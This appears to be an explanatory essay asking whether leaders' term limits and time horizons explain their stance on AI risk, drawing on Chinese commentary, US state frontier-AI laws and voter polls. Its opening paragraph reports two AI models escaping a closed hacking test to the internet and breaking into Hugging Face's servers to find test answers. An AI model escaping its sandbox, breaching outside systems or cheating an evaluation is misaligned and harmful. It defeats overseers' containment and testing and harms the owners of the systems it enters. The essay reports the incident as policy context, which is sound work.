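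A break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, may have made a government response more likely. 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) discussed it in July in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Two OpenAI models were taking a hacking test in a closed environment. They found a way out to the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compared them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers.

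Zhong Yan presented loss of control mostly through other people's opinions. The article reported the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance, followed by the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It also cited the break-in as evidence that America gave too little attention to safety. By November, Qing Yuan was stating the danger directly in the party's main journal, without attributing the claim to foreigners.

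The recommendations barely changed, though. Both authors want laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and assurance that AI always remains under human control. The July article's sentence on this recurs word for word in 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), the version of the November proposals published on the journal's website. The proposals, none of which would slow AI development, also leave companies room to experiment and suggest that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

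New capabilities may also have contributed. Chinese AI companies have begun to talk openly about models that improve themselves, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An official who had dismissed an intelligence explosion as an American fantasy might take the idea more seriously when a company in Beijing says it is working on one.

The biggest problem for the time-horizon explanation is that China is behind the United States in AI. A country in second place has more to gain from a shared limit than the country in first, whatever its leader's age. Qing Yuan complains about export controls on AI technology and cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for refusing to cooperate. The two countries' positions in the race predict what both presidents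 said in September at least as well as Xi's indefinite tenure and Trump's final term do.

If Xi keeps asking for limits on AI after China catches up, a long time horizon or a real fear of AI would become a better explanation for his position.

### Governors who can and cannot run again

Several American governors can be compared more closely because they have had to decide on similar bills. These bills cover only the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models.

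Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. He had won his second and last term in 2022, so he was term-limited both times, and he was 56 at the veto and 57 at the signing. But the bills were different. The first would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The second, SB 53, requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A group of experts that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended this emphasis on transparency.

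Newsom's case therefore shows a governor choosing the less burdensome of two precautions rather than becoming more far-sighted. Despite his term limit, he still had reason to court voters and donors, because he was widely expected to run for president in 2028.

Kathy Hochul of New York was planning to run for re-election. In December 2025, eleven months before the election, she signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. New York's law is somewhat stricter in places. For example, companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If fear of voters or industry money held governors back, Hochul should have been more cautious than California's governor.

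Illinois then went further with SB 315, a variation on the California and New York laws that also requires outside audits. According to thezvi, the bill was about to become law. Governor J.B. Pritzker was seeking a third term. In these three states, the governors facing re-election accepted laws at least as demanding as the one signed by the governor who was not.

This is weak evidence against an effect of term limits. In List and Sturm's study, the effect depended on what committed voters wanted, and it isn't clear how many voters are committed on AI. The three laws are also copies of one another, so they are closer to one decision than to three. And if 20 of the 50 governors could not run again, three governors picked at random would all be eligible for re-election about a fifth of the time.

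Jared Polis of Colorado moved in the opposite direction from Newsom. Kraus points out that Polis signed one of the first major state AI laws in 2024 but supported a federal ban on such laws by 2025. He was in his last term throughout. Colorado's law is mostly about discrimination by automated systems, but Polis is another governor who changed position while his age and eligibility for re-election stayed about the same.

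### Worried voters

American voters are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults hold that view, while only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties' supporters said it was too fast. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

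Trump called public fears about AI a hoax five weeks before a congressional election, when his party was on the ballot but he was not. This suggests that politicians do not simply follow public opinion. Either he misjudged the public or he thought few people would vote on the issue.

Voters may tell a pollster that AI worries them and then choose a candidate because of the price of food. If 2 percent of voters decided on AI alone, and three quarters of them wanted it to slow down, a candidate who promised restraint would gain a net one percentage point. That could decide a close race, but AI companies and their investors could campaign against the candidate and take away more votes than that.

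Neither poll result shows how many such voters there are. The midterm results don't show this either, because voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party. Rosenberg's account of Trump's news conference lists healthcare, immigration and tax breaks for films among the subjects Trump might work on with the new Democratic majority. AI is not on that list, although it would be an obvious choice if both parties thought it had just influenced how people voted.

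Data centers may influence votes more than superintelligence does, since people can see them being built and may blame them for their electricity bills. A government could respond by restricting construction, which might slow AI down even if nobody had considered the long term. Researchers who count such a restriction as attention to AI risk would wrongly credit the leader with foresight.

### What seven leaders can and cannot show

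Two of the seven leaders in the table, Trump and Macron, could not stand for the next term. With so few leaders, the strongest possible evidence that term-limited leaders do less about AI risk would be for these two to rank in the bottom two. Chance alone would produce that result about 5 percent of the time, because there are 21 ways to pick two leaders out of seven.

Even that result would depend on how the leaders were ranked. Trump would rank low if the criteria included his revocation of Biden's order, and higher if they included the testing framework, the accord with the companies and the talk of guardrails. Anyone who chose the criteria after reading the record could move him several places.

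The leaders' decisions are not independent either. Starmer's government and the American government both refused to sign the Paris statement, and Hochul worked from California's text. When a powerful country changes its position, several others tend to follow. A researcher who counts each of them as a separate case will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

Even these few cases are enough to refute the strong claim that a leader's remaining time in office determines whether they act on AI risk. Sunak and Biden both acted when they were close to leaving, and Trump revoked Biden's order with four secure years ahead of him. But they don't show whether Sunak would have passed a law if he had expected to win, or whether Trump would have kept Biden's order if he had been 50.

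These are case histories, and a statistical test of leaders' traits would need many more decisions by comparable officials. American states are the most likely source of these, because dozens of legislatures are considering AI bills and many governors have term limits. A researcher could follow the same governors before and after their last election, as Fouirnaies and Hall did with legislators, and record how strict each bill was and how soon each governor expected serious harm. The governors' expectations would be the hardest to collect, because few have stated them publicly.
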